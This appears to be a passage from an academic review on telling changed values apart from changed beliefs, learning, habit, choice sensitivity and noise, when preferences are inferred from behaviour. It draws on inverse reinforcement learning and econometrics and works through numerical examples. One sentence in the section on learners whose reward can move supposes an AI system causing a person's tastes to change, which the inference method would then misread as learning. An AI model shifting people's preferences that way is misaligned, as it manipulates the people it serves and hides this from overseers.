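Shehab and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by assuming that rewards rarely change. They look for a sequence of reward functions that fits the person's policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the last date and works backwards, extending the period for as long as one constant reward function can explain the policy. When none can, it records a switch and starts a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. If a switch could have happened at several dates, the algorithm returns the earliest.

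The proof does not show that the person's rewards switched so rarely. To test how often the method is right, Shehab and colleagues simulated agents in a five-by-five grid over 50 time steps, with five switches at random times. They repeated this for ten sets of rewards.

| Data available to the method | Average number of switches found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 |
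| 4,000,000 trajectories | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 |

A trajectory is one complete run of 50 steps, so even the last row amounts to watching the same person live through the same period 200,000 times. Nobody has such data about an individual. Pooling data from many people would require assuming that they all changed in the same way at the same times.

With too little data, the method also finds fewer switches than there were, so it tends to classify a changing person as stable. At 200 choices a month, for example, an ordinary test of the viewer's three rates all but rules out a constant rate. But at the 99.99% confidence level that Shehab and colleagues used, a constant reward function still fits within the margin of error, so the method would report no change. With unlimited data, it would report a switch between each month and the next, even if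 her tastes had drifted steadily.

For gradual changes, Shehab and colleagues offer another prior, which assumes that the rewards at every date are a weighted mixture of a few fixed features. In their test, the features were being at home and being at water, and the weights drifted at random. The method recovered both features, although the researchers had to align its output with the true features before comparing them, because many sets of features describe the same rewards equally well. In a maze with new barriers, the recovered rewards predicted behaviour almost as well as the true ones, with an average log-likelihood of −1.252 against −1.250. A method that assumed constant rewards scored −1.324, even though the researchers had given it the true features.

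Another option is to penalise changes in preferences directly. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, models organisations that repeatedly divide scarce resources according to hidden priorities, such as a hospital assigning intensive-care beds. The planner is known in this model, because each allocation is the best one under the priorities at the time. Cha estimates the sequence of priorities that best explains the allocations, with a penalty for the total distance that the priorities move.

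The priorities are identifiable because of a condition Cha assumes, not because of the penalty. The condition implies that no two nearby sets of priorities would make the same allocation optimal. Cha argues that, under this condition, if one set of priorities explains every allocation, then the priorities never changed. If the planner were unknown, the possibility that it is indifferent would rule out this inference. Even in Cha's setting the inference might fail, because the condition guarantees uniqueness only close to the true priorities, and a very different constant set might also fit.

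The penalty limits the effect of noise. Even when only one set of priorities fits exactly, a small error in the data can lead to a large error in the estimate. In an unfavourable case with linear conditions, an error of 0.01 in how well the priorities explain an allocation could correspond to an error of 1 in the priorities. An observer who estimated each date separately would then see large swings in preferences that had hardly changed. The penalty suppresses these swings, but it can also suppress real changes. If it grows with the square of each movement, the estimator will tend to spread a sudden change in preferences over the surrounding months.

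## Changed values or changed beliefs

Even an observer who knows a person's planner may be unable to tell whether her values or her beliefs have changed. Suppose he knows that she maximises expected utility, which means she weights the value of each possible result by the probability she gives it and takes the option with the highest total. She holds a voucher for a boat trip that runs only in sunshine, and it is worth 2 to her on a scale set by things that don't depend on the weather. She may give sunshine a probability of 0.5 and value the trip at 4, or give it 0.25 and value the trip at 8. Both products are 2, so she would trade the voucher for the same things either way.

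A week later, the voucher is worth only 1 to her. If she started with a probability of 0.5 for sunshine and a value of 4 for the trip, she may now think sunshine half as likely (0.25 × 4) or care half as much about the trip (0.5 × 2). Either change would lead her to make the same trades.

The observer could find her probability of sunshine by offering her a bet that pays money if the sun shines, but only if money is worth as much to her in sunshine as in rain. If she would spend it on drinks aboard the boat, it is worth more to her in sunshine, and the bet has the same problem as the voucher.

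### State-dependent utility

Utility is state-dependent if the value of a result depends on which state of the world is true. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that choices then reveal only the product of probability and utility. The expected utility of an option f is

Σ p(s) × u_s(f(s))

Here p(s) is the probability the person assigns to state s, and u_s(f(s)) is how much she values, in that state, what option f gives her. If we replace p(s) with any other nonzero probabilities q(s) and multiply each u_s by p(s)/q(s), the q(s) cancel, so every option keeps its expected utility and she makes the same choices.

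Because the same substitution works at every date, an observer can hold her probabilities constant for life and attribute every change in her choices to her utilities. He can't always hold her utilities constant and attribute the changes to her probabilities, because a change in the probability of a state multiplies the value of everything in that state by the same factor. Suppose she used to prefer tea to coffee when it rained and now prefers coffee when it rains. No change in her probability of rain can explain this. If she maximises expected utility, and the observer has described the drinks completely, her values have changed.

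*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example of how widely the beliefs consistent with one choice can differ. An illness has paralysed a man, who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must give him a 90% chance of recovery, because 0.9 × 10,000 equals 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she gives him a 10% chance.

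Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices, but only by assuming that utility is the same in every state. His axioms require only, roughly, that a person rank results the same way in every state, as the wife does if she prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers. Observers can test this ranking, but no choice among bets can test whether a dollar is worth equally much to her in both states. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption of equal utility a convention. As Tsakas recounts, Savage told Robert Aumann that the difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

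The convention matters if somebody wants to know whether the wife has lost hope, but not for predicting which insurance she will buy, because every combination of beliefs and utilities that fits her choices gives the same prediction.

Jacques Drèze objected to the convention and proposed studying people who can influence which state comes about. Suppose the wife can improve her husband's chances through the care she arranges, and she arranges different care under different insurance policies. Her probabilities then vary with the policy, while her utilities stay the same. An observer who attributed the wrong probabilities to her could fit her choices only by rescaling her utilities differently for each policy, which constant utilities rule out. Baccelli proves that only one account of her probabilities and utilities fits if her influence is varied enough to give her as many linearly independent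 sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that exerting this influence does not itself make her worse off and that her utilities never depend on which policy she holds.

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini later claimed that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that a person can influence the states. If so, her choices about the boat trip could not separate the two, since she can't influence the sun. Baccelli disputes this. Some people who are unsure of the odds judge each option by the least favourable probabilities they consider possible. Their effective probabilities also vary from option to option, so the same proof can identify their beliefs even if they influence nothing. This approach does not help with someone who maximises ordinary expected utility, and it yields a range of probabilities that may reflect a dislike of uncertainty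 as well as belief.

In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using the choices a person would make under stipulated probabilities. If the voucher would be worth 2 to its owner at a stipulated 50% chance of sunshine, the trip is worth 4 to her. The observer can repeat the question after the voucher has lost half its value. If she still answers 2, her belief has changed, and if she answers 1, she cares less about the trip. The drawback is that these choices are hypothetical. The video service that shows viewers the share of good clips gets similar data from real choices, provided viewers trust the figure.

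Tsakas proposes using bets on a related event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a trial that gives him a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise a placebo. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets on the pill reveal her beliefs about it. Say she bets as if the chance that he took the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These figures are consistent with the 50% chance of receiving the drug only if she gives recovery a 25% chance overall. She thinks a recovery has a 20% chance of being on the placebo, so she gives a 5% chance to his getting the placebo and recovering. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must give him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug, which was her belief before the trial.

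The method works only if she knows the odds of getting the drug, expects it to affect his recovery, and expects the placebo to do nothing. An observer cannot verify all of this from bets, but it is easier to believe that she is indifferent between two pills than that she is indifferent to her husband's health. If her insurance choices changed, an observer could repeat the exercise to find out whether her belief had changed too.

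### Inferring payoffs from sequences of decisions

Econometricians face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who repeatedly choose among a few options and consider later consequences. For example, a woman who decides each year whether to take a job may consider how it will affect her household's income in later years. Her choice depends on the immediate payoff, how likely she thinks each later state is, and her discount factor, the weight she gives next year relative to this one.

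John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not in general identify such models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how much remains undetermined. Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting unknowns. Suppose the woman chooses between two actions in each of three states. The model has nineteen unknown numbers, of which six are her rewards, twelve describe her beliefs about the next state, and one is her discount factor. Her policy consists of only three probabilities, one for each state, so knowing it is not enough to determine the unknowns.

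One simple reward function fits any policy. It comes from setting the value of every state to zero in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's equation for someone who follows the logit rule. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. Because every future state has a value of zero, these rewards fit her behaviour with any beliefs about the future and any discount factor. They change whenever her behaviour changes.

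Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor*, note that Magnac and Thesmar's result also implies that, without additional restrictions, no data on choices can contradict the model. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the estimated payoffs are right.

To get a unique answer, econometricians usually fix the discount factor, the distribution of the momentary shocks, and the payoff of one reference action in every state. They also assume rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs about what happens next match the actual probabilities. In the example with three states, these assumptions leave three unknown rewards and three choice probabilities to determine them. But each assumption can make some other change look like a change in values.

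| Fixed in advance | Change the analyst overlooks | What the analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | She becomes more patient | She has come to like jobs that pay off later |
| Distribution of shocks | Her moods become more variable | She cares less about the difference between her options |
| Payoff of staying home, the reference action | Staying home becomes more pleasant | She has come to dislike work |
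| Beliefs | She becomes too optimistic about where a job leads | She has come to like work |

Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of serialised fiction, in which the reference action is to stop reading and its payoff is set to zero. That assumption is reasonable for readers at a single point in time. But if a rival app later gives them something better to do, the same assumption will make them seem to like the story less than before.

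Analysts can replace some of these assumptions with others. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) recall Charles Manski's point that choices cannot identify both the discount factor and unrestricted payoffs. An exclusion restriction can help, such as the assumption that two situations offer the same immediate payoffs but different prospects. Any difference in behaviour between them must then come from concern for the future. Abbring and Daljord show that such restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values in models with a final period. The restrictions also make the model testable, because some behaviour would contradict it.

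### Rational expectations as a tie-breaker

When values and beliefs explain a choice equally well, an analyst can choose between them by assuming rational expectations. Suppose 38% of clips were good throughout, but the viewer whose clip rate rose from 30% to 60% came to believe that 80% were. Under this assumption, the analyst sets her belief at 38%. To explain her behaviour, he then has to raise his estimate of a good clip's worth to her from 3 to 6.3, and he reports that her taste for good clips has more than doubled.

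The analyst can also make the opposite error. Suppose the share of good clips really rose to 80% without her noticing, while her taste for them grew. The analyst then wrongly assumes she believes the share is 80% and reports that her tastes stayed the same.

There is evidence against rational expectations in some settings. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, cite research in which people's beliefs about their own life expectancy differed from actuarial tables by enough to make the young save 30% too little. Analysts can also make assumptions about people's values and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected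 their chances.

An and colleagues show that under certain conditions an analyst can infer both payoffs and beliefs from choices. They assume the discount factor and the distribution of shocks are known, and use the fact that the future matters less as a final period approaches.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a woman has two working years left, her household income is either low or high, and staying home has a payoff of zero at either level. Her choices in the final year reflect only that year's payoffs, because she has no later year to consider. She takes a job that year with probability 50% if her household income is low and 73% if it is high. The logit rule then implies that entering the final year with a high income is worth 0.62 more to her than entering it with a low one.

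Suppose that in the year before, with a low income, she takes a job with probability 58%. Her final-year choices implied that a job at low income has a payoff of zero, so the 8 points above 50% must come from the effect she expects the job to have on next year's income. The log odds of taking the job are 0.32. If she doesn't discount the future, she must believe that a job raises the chance of a high income by 0.32/0.62, or about 52 percentage points.

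This calculation assumes that she likes working as much in one year as in the other. If a job at low income had a payoff of 0.32 in the earlier year and zero in the final one, she would make the same choices while believing that a job had no effect on her income. With more than two levels of income, one pair of years isn't enough, so the analyst has to combine several years and assume that her beliefs are constant too. An and colleagues make both assumptions, and assuming constant beliefs rules out learning.

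Their result therefore separates payoffs from beliefs when neither is changing. An analyst could apply it to two long periods to find out which of the two had changed, but would have to assume that both were constant within each period. If there is no final period, behaviour need not vary over time in the way the method requires. In that case, An and colleagues use another variable that affects payoffs linearly and that the analyst knows how to track over time.

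They applied the method to American survey data on women's employment. By their estimates, women overestimated both the chance that a low household income would rise and the chance that a high one would fall. In simulations with accurate beliefs, women with low and middle incomes worked more and women with high incomes worked less. Because the estimates of beliefs come from choices alone, a change in tastes for work during the period could have appeared as a mistaken belief.

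Even when the conditions for identification hold, the data may contain very little information. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms whose payoffs are affected by a rival. The analyst can infer this effect only if the rival's behaviour varies. In their data on American airlines, the interval for the effect that was easiest to estimate was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units.

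Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover both rewards and beliefs without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify. This applies to inverse reinforcement learning as well as to econometrics. Newer "model-free" methods learn rewards directly from recorded sequences of states and actions, without estimating how likely each next state is. They still assume that people's expectations matched what the record shows, so they implicitly depend on rational expectations.

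The review also reports that models fitted to the control group in field experiments have accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is good evidence that rewards and beliefs together predict behaviour well, but weaker evidence that the models separate the two correctly. As Rawat and Rust note, some predictions about new conditions are the same for every set of rewards that fits the data.

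### When beliefs are part of what a person values

So far, beliefs have mattered only as a guide to what will happen, but they can also affect a person's well-being directly. Someone who thinks she may be ill can suffer from dread, even if she turns out to be healthy. Economists call preferences of this kind belief-dependent.

Suppose a woman would suffer a loss of 10 from being ill, and also suffers dread of 4 times her probability p of being ill. Her total expected loss is 10p + 4p, or 14p, which is 7 if p is 0.5. Now suppose she learns to stop dreading illness, while her probability of being ill and her valuation of illness itself stay the same. Her expected loss falls to 5. An observer who ignores dread may conclude either that she minds illness less, with the loss from being ill down from 14 to 10, or that she thinks it less likely, with p down from 0.5 to 0.36.

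Her attitude to information may reveal the dread. If beliefs mattered to her only as a guide to action, she would have no reason to refuse a free and harmless medical test. She may refuse one if being certain of illness is disproportionately worse for her than suspecting it. But dread that rises in proportion to p, as in this example, gives her no reason to refuse, because the test might raise her dread or remove it but would leave it unchanged on average.

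What people want can also affect what they believe. Tsakas points out that theories of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to be true, rely on state-dependent utility. An experimenter who measures such beliefs through bets while assuming that utility is the same in every state is making that assumption where it is least likely to hold.

Whether a change counts as one of belief or of value can also depend on how the observer describes outcomes. Suppose a woman enjoys a colleague's gift less after learning that he expects a favour in return. If the outcome is "receiving the gift", she now values it less. If it is "receiving a gift she believes to be generous", she may value that as much as before and have changed only her belief about this gift.

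Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work on the philosophy of rational choice, distinguish between basic and derived preferences. Basic preferences are about fully described outcomes. Derived preferences are about things such as actions, whose outcomes the person may be unsure of. New information can change her derived preferences while her basic preferences stay the same. The viewer's preference between the next clip and a documentary is derived, because it depends on how likely she thinks the clip is to be good. Her preference for a good clip over a documentary looks basic, but it may depend on her beliefs about what makes a clip good. If she likes clips because she thinks they keep her informed, this preference is derived as well, and it could change if she found out that they don't.

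Dietrich and List also allow preferences to change without new information. In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), they model a person's preferences as depending on the properties of an option that are salient to her, meaning those that motivate her at the time. Suppose someone stops buying meat after watching a film about slaughterhouses. Her shopping looks the same whether the film taught her new facts or only made vivid what she already knew. In the first case, her preference for meat may have been derived, and she may always have cared about animals. In the second, her beliefs are the same and her preferences have changed.

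## Changed values or learning, changing rationality and noise

People can be wrong about their own tastes as well as about the world. Someone who starts using a new taxi service may have found out that she likes it, in which case her reward function is the same as before. She may have come to like it by using it, in which case her values have changed. Or she may still expect to dislike it and be trying it once to make sure.

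### Discovering a taste

*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) describes a commuter named Alice in a city where Uber has just started operating. She knows how much she likes the bus but not how much she would like Uber, and she suspects that the bus is better. One morning she takes the bus because she expects to start walking to a new job the next day. During the day she learns that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, so she takes an Uber home. An observer who inferred her tastes from each choice separately would conclude that they had reversed.

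Suppose a bus ride is worth 5 to a commuter, and she thinks an Uber ride has a 30% chance of being worth 8 and a 70% chance of being worth 3. She expects 4.5 from Uber, so she takes the bus if she will never face the choice again. If she will face it once more, trying Uber first gives her an expected 4.5 now and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9 next time, since she can go back to the bus if Uber disappoints her. The total is 10.4, compared with 10 for two bus rides, so she tries Uber. The prospect of a second ride changes her choice because she can use what she learns from the first, even though her tastes and her beliefs about them are the same in both cases.

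Cooke's general formula for the value of consuming c now and choosing from a menu A later is

W(c, A) = Σ_u μ(u) × [u(c) + δ × max_{q in A} E(q | u(c))]

Here u ranges over the utility functions Alice thinks she might have, μ(u) is the probability she gives each one, and δ is the weight she puts on the later choice. E(q | u(c)) is how much she expects to like q once she knows how much she likes c. A ride with Lyft, Uber's competitor, could therefore teach her something about Uber. Cooke proves that reversals like Alice's partly reveal what she is unsure about. To recover every utility function she considers possible, an observer also needs her choices among certain small menus, which work like financial options.

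If Alice enjoys the ride and keeps using Uber, she may have discovered a taste or acquired one. Cooke's model excludes acquired tastes by assuming that the value of being committed to Uber tomorrow does not depend on what she takes today. She would value a non-refundable Uber ride tomorrow at 4.5 whether or not she takes Uber today, because she can't expect to be pleasantly surprised on average. If she thought that riding would make her fonder of Uber, she would value tomorrow's ride more highly if she were taking Uber today. Her advance bookings could therefore distinguish the two explanations, but only if she foresees the change in her tastes.

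Choices can also become stable before people have discovered what they like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, model a person whose tastes are fixed but who learns them only by trying things, which means giving up something else. She reverses some choices while she is learning, but eventually stops, even though she has never found some goods worth trying. She is more likely to leave a good untried if she is impatient, risk-averse or poor, or if the good is rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. Pessimistic mistakes last longer than optimistic ones because people avoid trying the goods they underrate. In an online experiment, Delaney and colleagues confirmed nearly every prediction they could test, although people made even more errors than the model predicts.

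Years of stable choices are weak evidence that a later change is a change in values. One of the three researchers thought celeriac tasted bad until she tried it and liked it. Her shopping record would show a long period without celeriac and then a lasting switch to buying it, exactly as if her tastes had changed.

### Inferring what a learner wants

Several methods infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for a single reward function that explains every update to the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner improves by stochastic gradient descent, taking small steps in whatever direction looks best from her recent experience.

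In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider two kinds of learner and ask what an observer can guarantee under more general assumptions. The learner sees the rewards she receives, while the observer sees only her actions.

A no-regret learner does almost as well in the long run as if she had known the best action from the start. Her total regret is how much worse she does than if she had always taken that action, and it must grow more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if total regret equals the square root of the number of choices, it is 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per choice.

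A Boltzmann-convergent learner follows the logit rule with a constant beta, using her current estimates of the rewards. The total error in these estimates must grow more slowly than the number of choices she makes. She always has some chance of taking each action, whereas a no-regret learner may settle on one for good.

In the table, "possible" means that the observer's total error can grow more slowly than the number of choices, so his average error per choice approaches zero.

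| What the observer tries to infer | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-convergent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Her best action | Possible | Open |
| The logit policy for her true rewards | Impossible | Open |
| Her reward for every action | Impossible | Possible once she has tried every action |

To infer a no-regret learner's best action, the observer can assume that whatever she did last is best. If no action is more than 1 worse than the best, his total loss is at most 1 more than her regret. (This is for a learner who always faces the same situation. With several situations, he copies her last action in each.)

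He can't do the same for her other rewards. Suppose she takes the bus every day. She has no regret if the bus is worth 1 and every other option 0, or if all the options are equally good. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate he makes is wrong by a fixed amount every day in at least one of them.

The observer can estimate a Boltzmann-convergent learner's rewards from how often she has taken each action so far. He takes the logarithm of each action's share, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by beta. If she has taken the bus 75% of the time and a taxi 25%, the estimates are 0.55 for the bus and −0.55 for the taxi when beta is 1, and half as large when beta is 2. He therefore has to know beta in advance, and the estimates only show how each reward compares with the average reward.

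Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture bounds for the two open cases. Their result about rewards already implies a weaker guarantee for the best action. If each estimated reward is off by at most e, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action. The conjectured bounds would also cover the period before she has tried everything.

### If the learner's reward can move

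All these results assume that the learner has one true reward function that never changes. But a Boltzmann-convergent learner's choices depend only on her current estimates, so someone who knew her own tastes perfectly would make the same choices if her tastes followed the same path as those estimates. The true reward function matters only as the point that the estimates converge to.

A person whose tastes changed once and then stayed constant therefore also meets the convergence condition, with her final tastes as the "true" ones. The method would eventually recover those tastes, but it would treat everything she wanted before the change as error. If an AI system had caused the change, an observer using this method would report that she had learned what she liked.

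If her tastes keep changing, the method can fail altogether, because it averages over her whole history. Someone who chooses the bus 25% of the time for 100 days and 75% of the time for the next 100 averages 50%, which looks like indifference, although she was never indifferent. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt to a task from examples without retraining, similarly notes that behaviour that was optimal before a change in rewards can be misleading afterwards.

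Copying her last action works better. If she always does what she currently likes best, the observer loses at most 1 at the start and 1 each time her tastes change. The observer can therefore keep up with what she wants now without knowing whether she learned something or her tastes changed.

Krishnamurthy also gives a method for following a reward that occasionally jumps. The observer updates his estimate of the reward in steps of constant size, so the estimate never settles, as it would if the steps shrank. The method assumes that the learner follows the gradient of the current reward, so it can track a changing reward but cannot test whether the reward or the learner's way of pursuing it has changed.

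An observer who does know that tastes are fixed and how people learn can sometimes infer more from a beginner than from an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. Suppose the outcomes are switched half the time. Both actions are then equally likely to lead to an apple, so an observer can't tell from an expert's choices which fruit she prefers. A beginner doesn't know this, so if she gets an apple and then repeats the action, she probably prefers apples.

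Giles and Chan also used potential shaping to construct four reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, so watching simulated experts could never distinguish them. After watching 500 runs by a simulated beginner with a beta of 5, the observer was almost certain which one was right, because a beginner reacts to the rewards she receives along the way, and shaping alters these.

This advantage depends on the observer recognising a beginner. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, the observer first gave each a probability of 4%. When he mistook a beginner for an expert, or an expert for a beginner, he still gave the true function barely more than 4% after 181 runs. The earliest runs misled him most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them.

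### Habit and lasting differences between people

People who have made a choice before are often more likely to make it than people who have not. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two explanations. In true state dependence, making the choice alters preferences, prices or constraints that affect later choices. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that the analyst has not measured, and a past choice predicts later ones only because these differences affect both.

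Suppose half of all shoppers buy a certain coffee 90% of the time, the other half buy it 10% of the time, and these rates never change. Of those who bought it last week, 82% buy it this week, compared with 18% of those who didn't. An analyst who pools everyone's data could easily conclude that buying the coffee makes people like it.

Heckman compares such cases to people drawing balls from urns. A person makes the choice whenever she draws a red ball.

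| What happens to the urns | What this represents | Do earlier draws help to predict later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mixture, which never changes | Identical people without habits | No |
| Each person has her own mixture, which never changes | Lasting differences | Yes, however long ago they were |
| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls | True state dependence | Yes, because they changed the urn |
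| Random balls replace some of the contents after every draw, whatever its colour | Drift unrelated to past choices | Yes, but less as time passes |

State dependence differs from value change. A woman's work experience can raise her wage and so make her more likely to work next year, even if her values stay the same. With random drift, her values may change, but the state dependence is spurious because her choices did not cause the change.

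To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a history for each person. The analyst can then remove lasting differences by giving each person her own baseline rate, and test whether past choices still predict later ones. Heckman did this with a more flexible model of married women's employment. Past employment remained an important influence on current employment for women past their childbearing years, but the effect seemed weak for younger women. Analyses that did not control properly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect. The unmeasured differences also faded over time, as they do in the urns with random replacement.

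Even with individual baselines, a person's recent choices predict her next ones if her tastes drift. A past discount can help separate this drift from the effect of earlier purchases. If a one-week offer persuades people to buy the coffee, and they still buy more of it than before once the price returns to normal, their purchases during the offer probably affected their later choices. This assumes that the offer was unrelated to any drift in their tastes and that they learned nothing about the coffee from the offer itself.

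### Learning and loyalty in brand choice

Marketing researchers have used records of supermarket purchases to try to separate learning from taste. In a typical learning model, a shopper starts with an uncertain belief about how good each brand is and revises it after every purchase. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013), a survey of two decades of this work, argues that such models have greatly improved understanding of brand loyalty. For example, a shopper may keep buying a familiar brand because she is less sure about the others.

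A purchase record usually starts long after people have formed opinions about coffee or detergent. If an analyst ignores differences in those opinions, they may show up in the model as rapid learning. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* tests for this with a survey of shoppers' brand preferences and a record of their purchases. The measured beliefs predicted purchases quite well. Without them, the model vastly overstated how much people were learning about packaged goods. Adding them also substantially changed the estimates of how individual shoppers learned.

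Estimates of brand loyalty are subject to the same bias. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* also combines a survey with purchases by the same people, and reports that the standard model underestimates the importance of their brand preferences and overestimates their loyalty. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) find that wrong assumptions about what shoppers had bought before the record began can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of up to 2 or 2.5, even in fairly long records.

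Even so, some of the effect seems to be real. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that shoppers still tended to repeat past purchases after flexible controls for lasting differences between shoppers, and that drifting tastes did not explain this. They compared three possible causes: loyalty, in which buying or using a product changes the shopper's preferences; the effort of searching for alternatives; and learning. They concluded that their data fitted loyalty but not the other two.

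This is some of the best evidence in this literature that choosing something can make people want it more. Learning about a product that doesn't change should have less effect as a shopper gains experience, whereas loyalty need not weaken. But a lasting effect could also come from the planner, because a shopper who buys last week's brand to save thought would leave much the same record as one who had grown fond of it.

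### Less care or weaker preferences

With more than two options, the logit rule makes the probability of choosing option a proportional to exp(beta × U(a)), where U(a) is the value of a to the person choosing. As with two options, only the product of beta and the values affects the person's choices. An analyst who assumes beta is constant over time will therefore mistake any change in beta for a change in what the person wants.

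Suppose a shopper buys three brands, A, B and C. At first beta × U is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| After beta halves | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| After every difference in value halves | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| After only A falls, from 2 to 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |

She may have become less careful, or the choice of brand may have come to matter less to her. Further purchases of these brands, however many, can't distinguish between these explanations. In the last row, however, she chooses A and B equally often, and both more often than C. A change in beta alone couldn't produce that pattern, so an analyst who assumes the logit rule and constant beliefs can conclude that A has lost value relative to the others.

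The analyst could use prices to measure beta. If the shopper now also reacts half as strongly to a price difference, her choice sensitivity has probably fallen. If she reacts to prices as strongly as before, the brands matter less to her. This assumes that money is worth as much to her as it was, and a pay rise could make her less sensitive to prices without making her careless. In addition, the study that combined a survey with purchases found that standard models overestimate price sensitivity.

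Learning adds another ambiguity. In a simple model of human reinforcement learning, a person starts with an estimate of zero for a new option and, after each try, moves her estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward she received. This α is her learning rate. If the option always gives a reward of R, her estimate after n tries is R × (1 − (1 − α)^n). If the alternative is worth zero, the log odds that she chooses the new option are

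beta × R × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

After one try this is β × R × α, so a slow learner who chooses carefully can behave exactly like a fast learner who chooses erratically. Here are the predictions for two such people when R is 1.

| Tries so far | Slow and careful (α = 0.1, beta = 4) | Fast and erratic (α = 0.2, beta = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 73% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 97% | 88% |

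An analyst who observes enough tries can tell the two people apart, because the learning rate determines how quickly their choices level off and beta × R determines where. But if the options are constantly replaced, as they are in a video feed, every record covers only the early tries, and a person whose learning has slowed can look like one who has become more erratic. The analyst can never estimate beta and R separately, because the formula contains only their product.

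Researchers can use a parameter-recovery test to check whether a model has this kind of problem. They simulate people with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and see whether it returns the right values. Giles and Chan ran such a test for rewards. They varied λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the learner relies on the rewards that follow an action rather than on her estimate of what will follow. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% after 181 runs, up from 4% at the start. But large errors in the assumed λ could be almost as harmful as assuming that she was not learning at all.

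The result is encouraging for observers who know only roughly how someone learns. But the simulation does not test the trade-off between learning rate and choice sensitivity, because the observer knew both beta and the fixed schedule on which the simulated learners reduced their learning rates.

Chance variation can look like any of these changes if an analyst selects people because their behaviour changed. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each buy coffee 20 times a month, with a constant 45% chance of choosing coffee A each time. In any month, about 131 of them will choose it at least 12 times. A retailer who selected these shoppers would see what looked like a new taste for coffee A, but the next month they would choose it about 9 times on average.

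### Patterns over time

The shape of a change can favour one explanation over another, but only with an assumption that the record itself does not supply.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices change quickly after the first few tries, then level off | Discovery of a fixed taste | Tastes do not themselves move towards a resting point |
| A person tries something unpromising when she has many similar choices ahead, but not when she has few | Gathering information | She plans ahead, and the observer knows what choices she expects |
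| Each purchase makes the next more likely, however experienced the shopper is | An acquired taste | She does not repeat purchases merely to save effort |
| All preferences weaken in the same proportion and recover after rest | Lower choice sensitivity | Rest does not change what she values |
| Her ranking of familiar options reverses and stays reversed | Changed values | Her beliefs are constant and she does not come to choose what she values less |
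| The change disappears in the next sample | Noise | Nothing else changed back at the same time |

New information can separate some cases that look alike. Suppose two people have both started drinking a certain coffee every day, and a trustworthy report says that most people with their tastes prefer another brand. The first person has tried only this coffee, so the report gives her a reason to try the other brand. The second knows both brands well and has grown fond of hers, so she has no reason to act on the report. But someone who had tried both and discovered that she was an exception would ignore it too, so ignoring the report doesn't show whether a person's tastes have changed or she has learned what she already liked.

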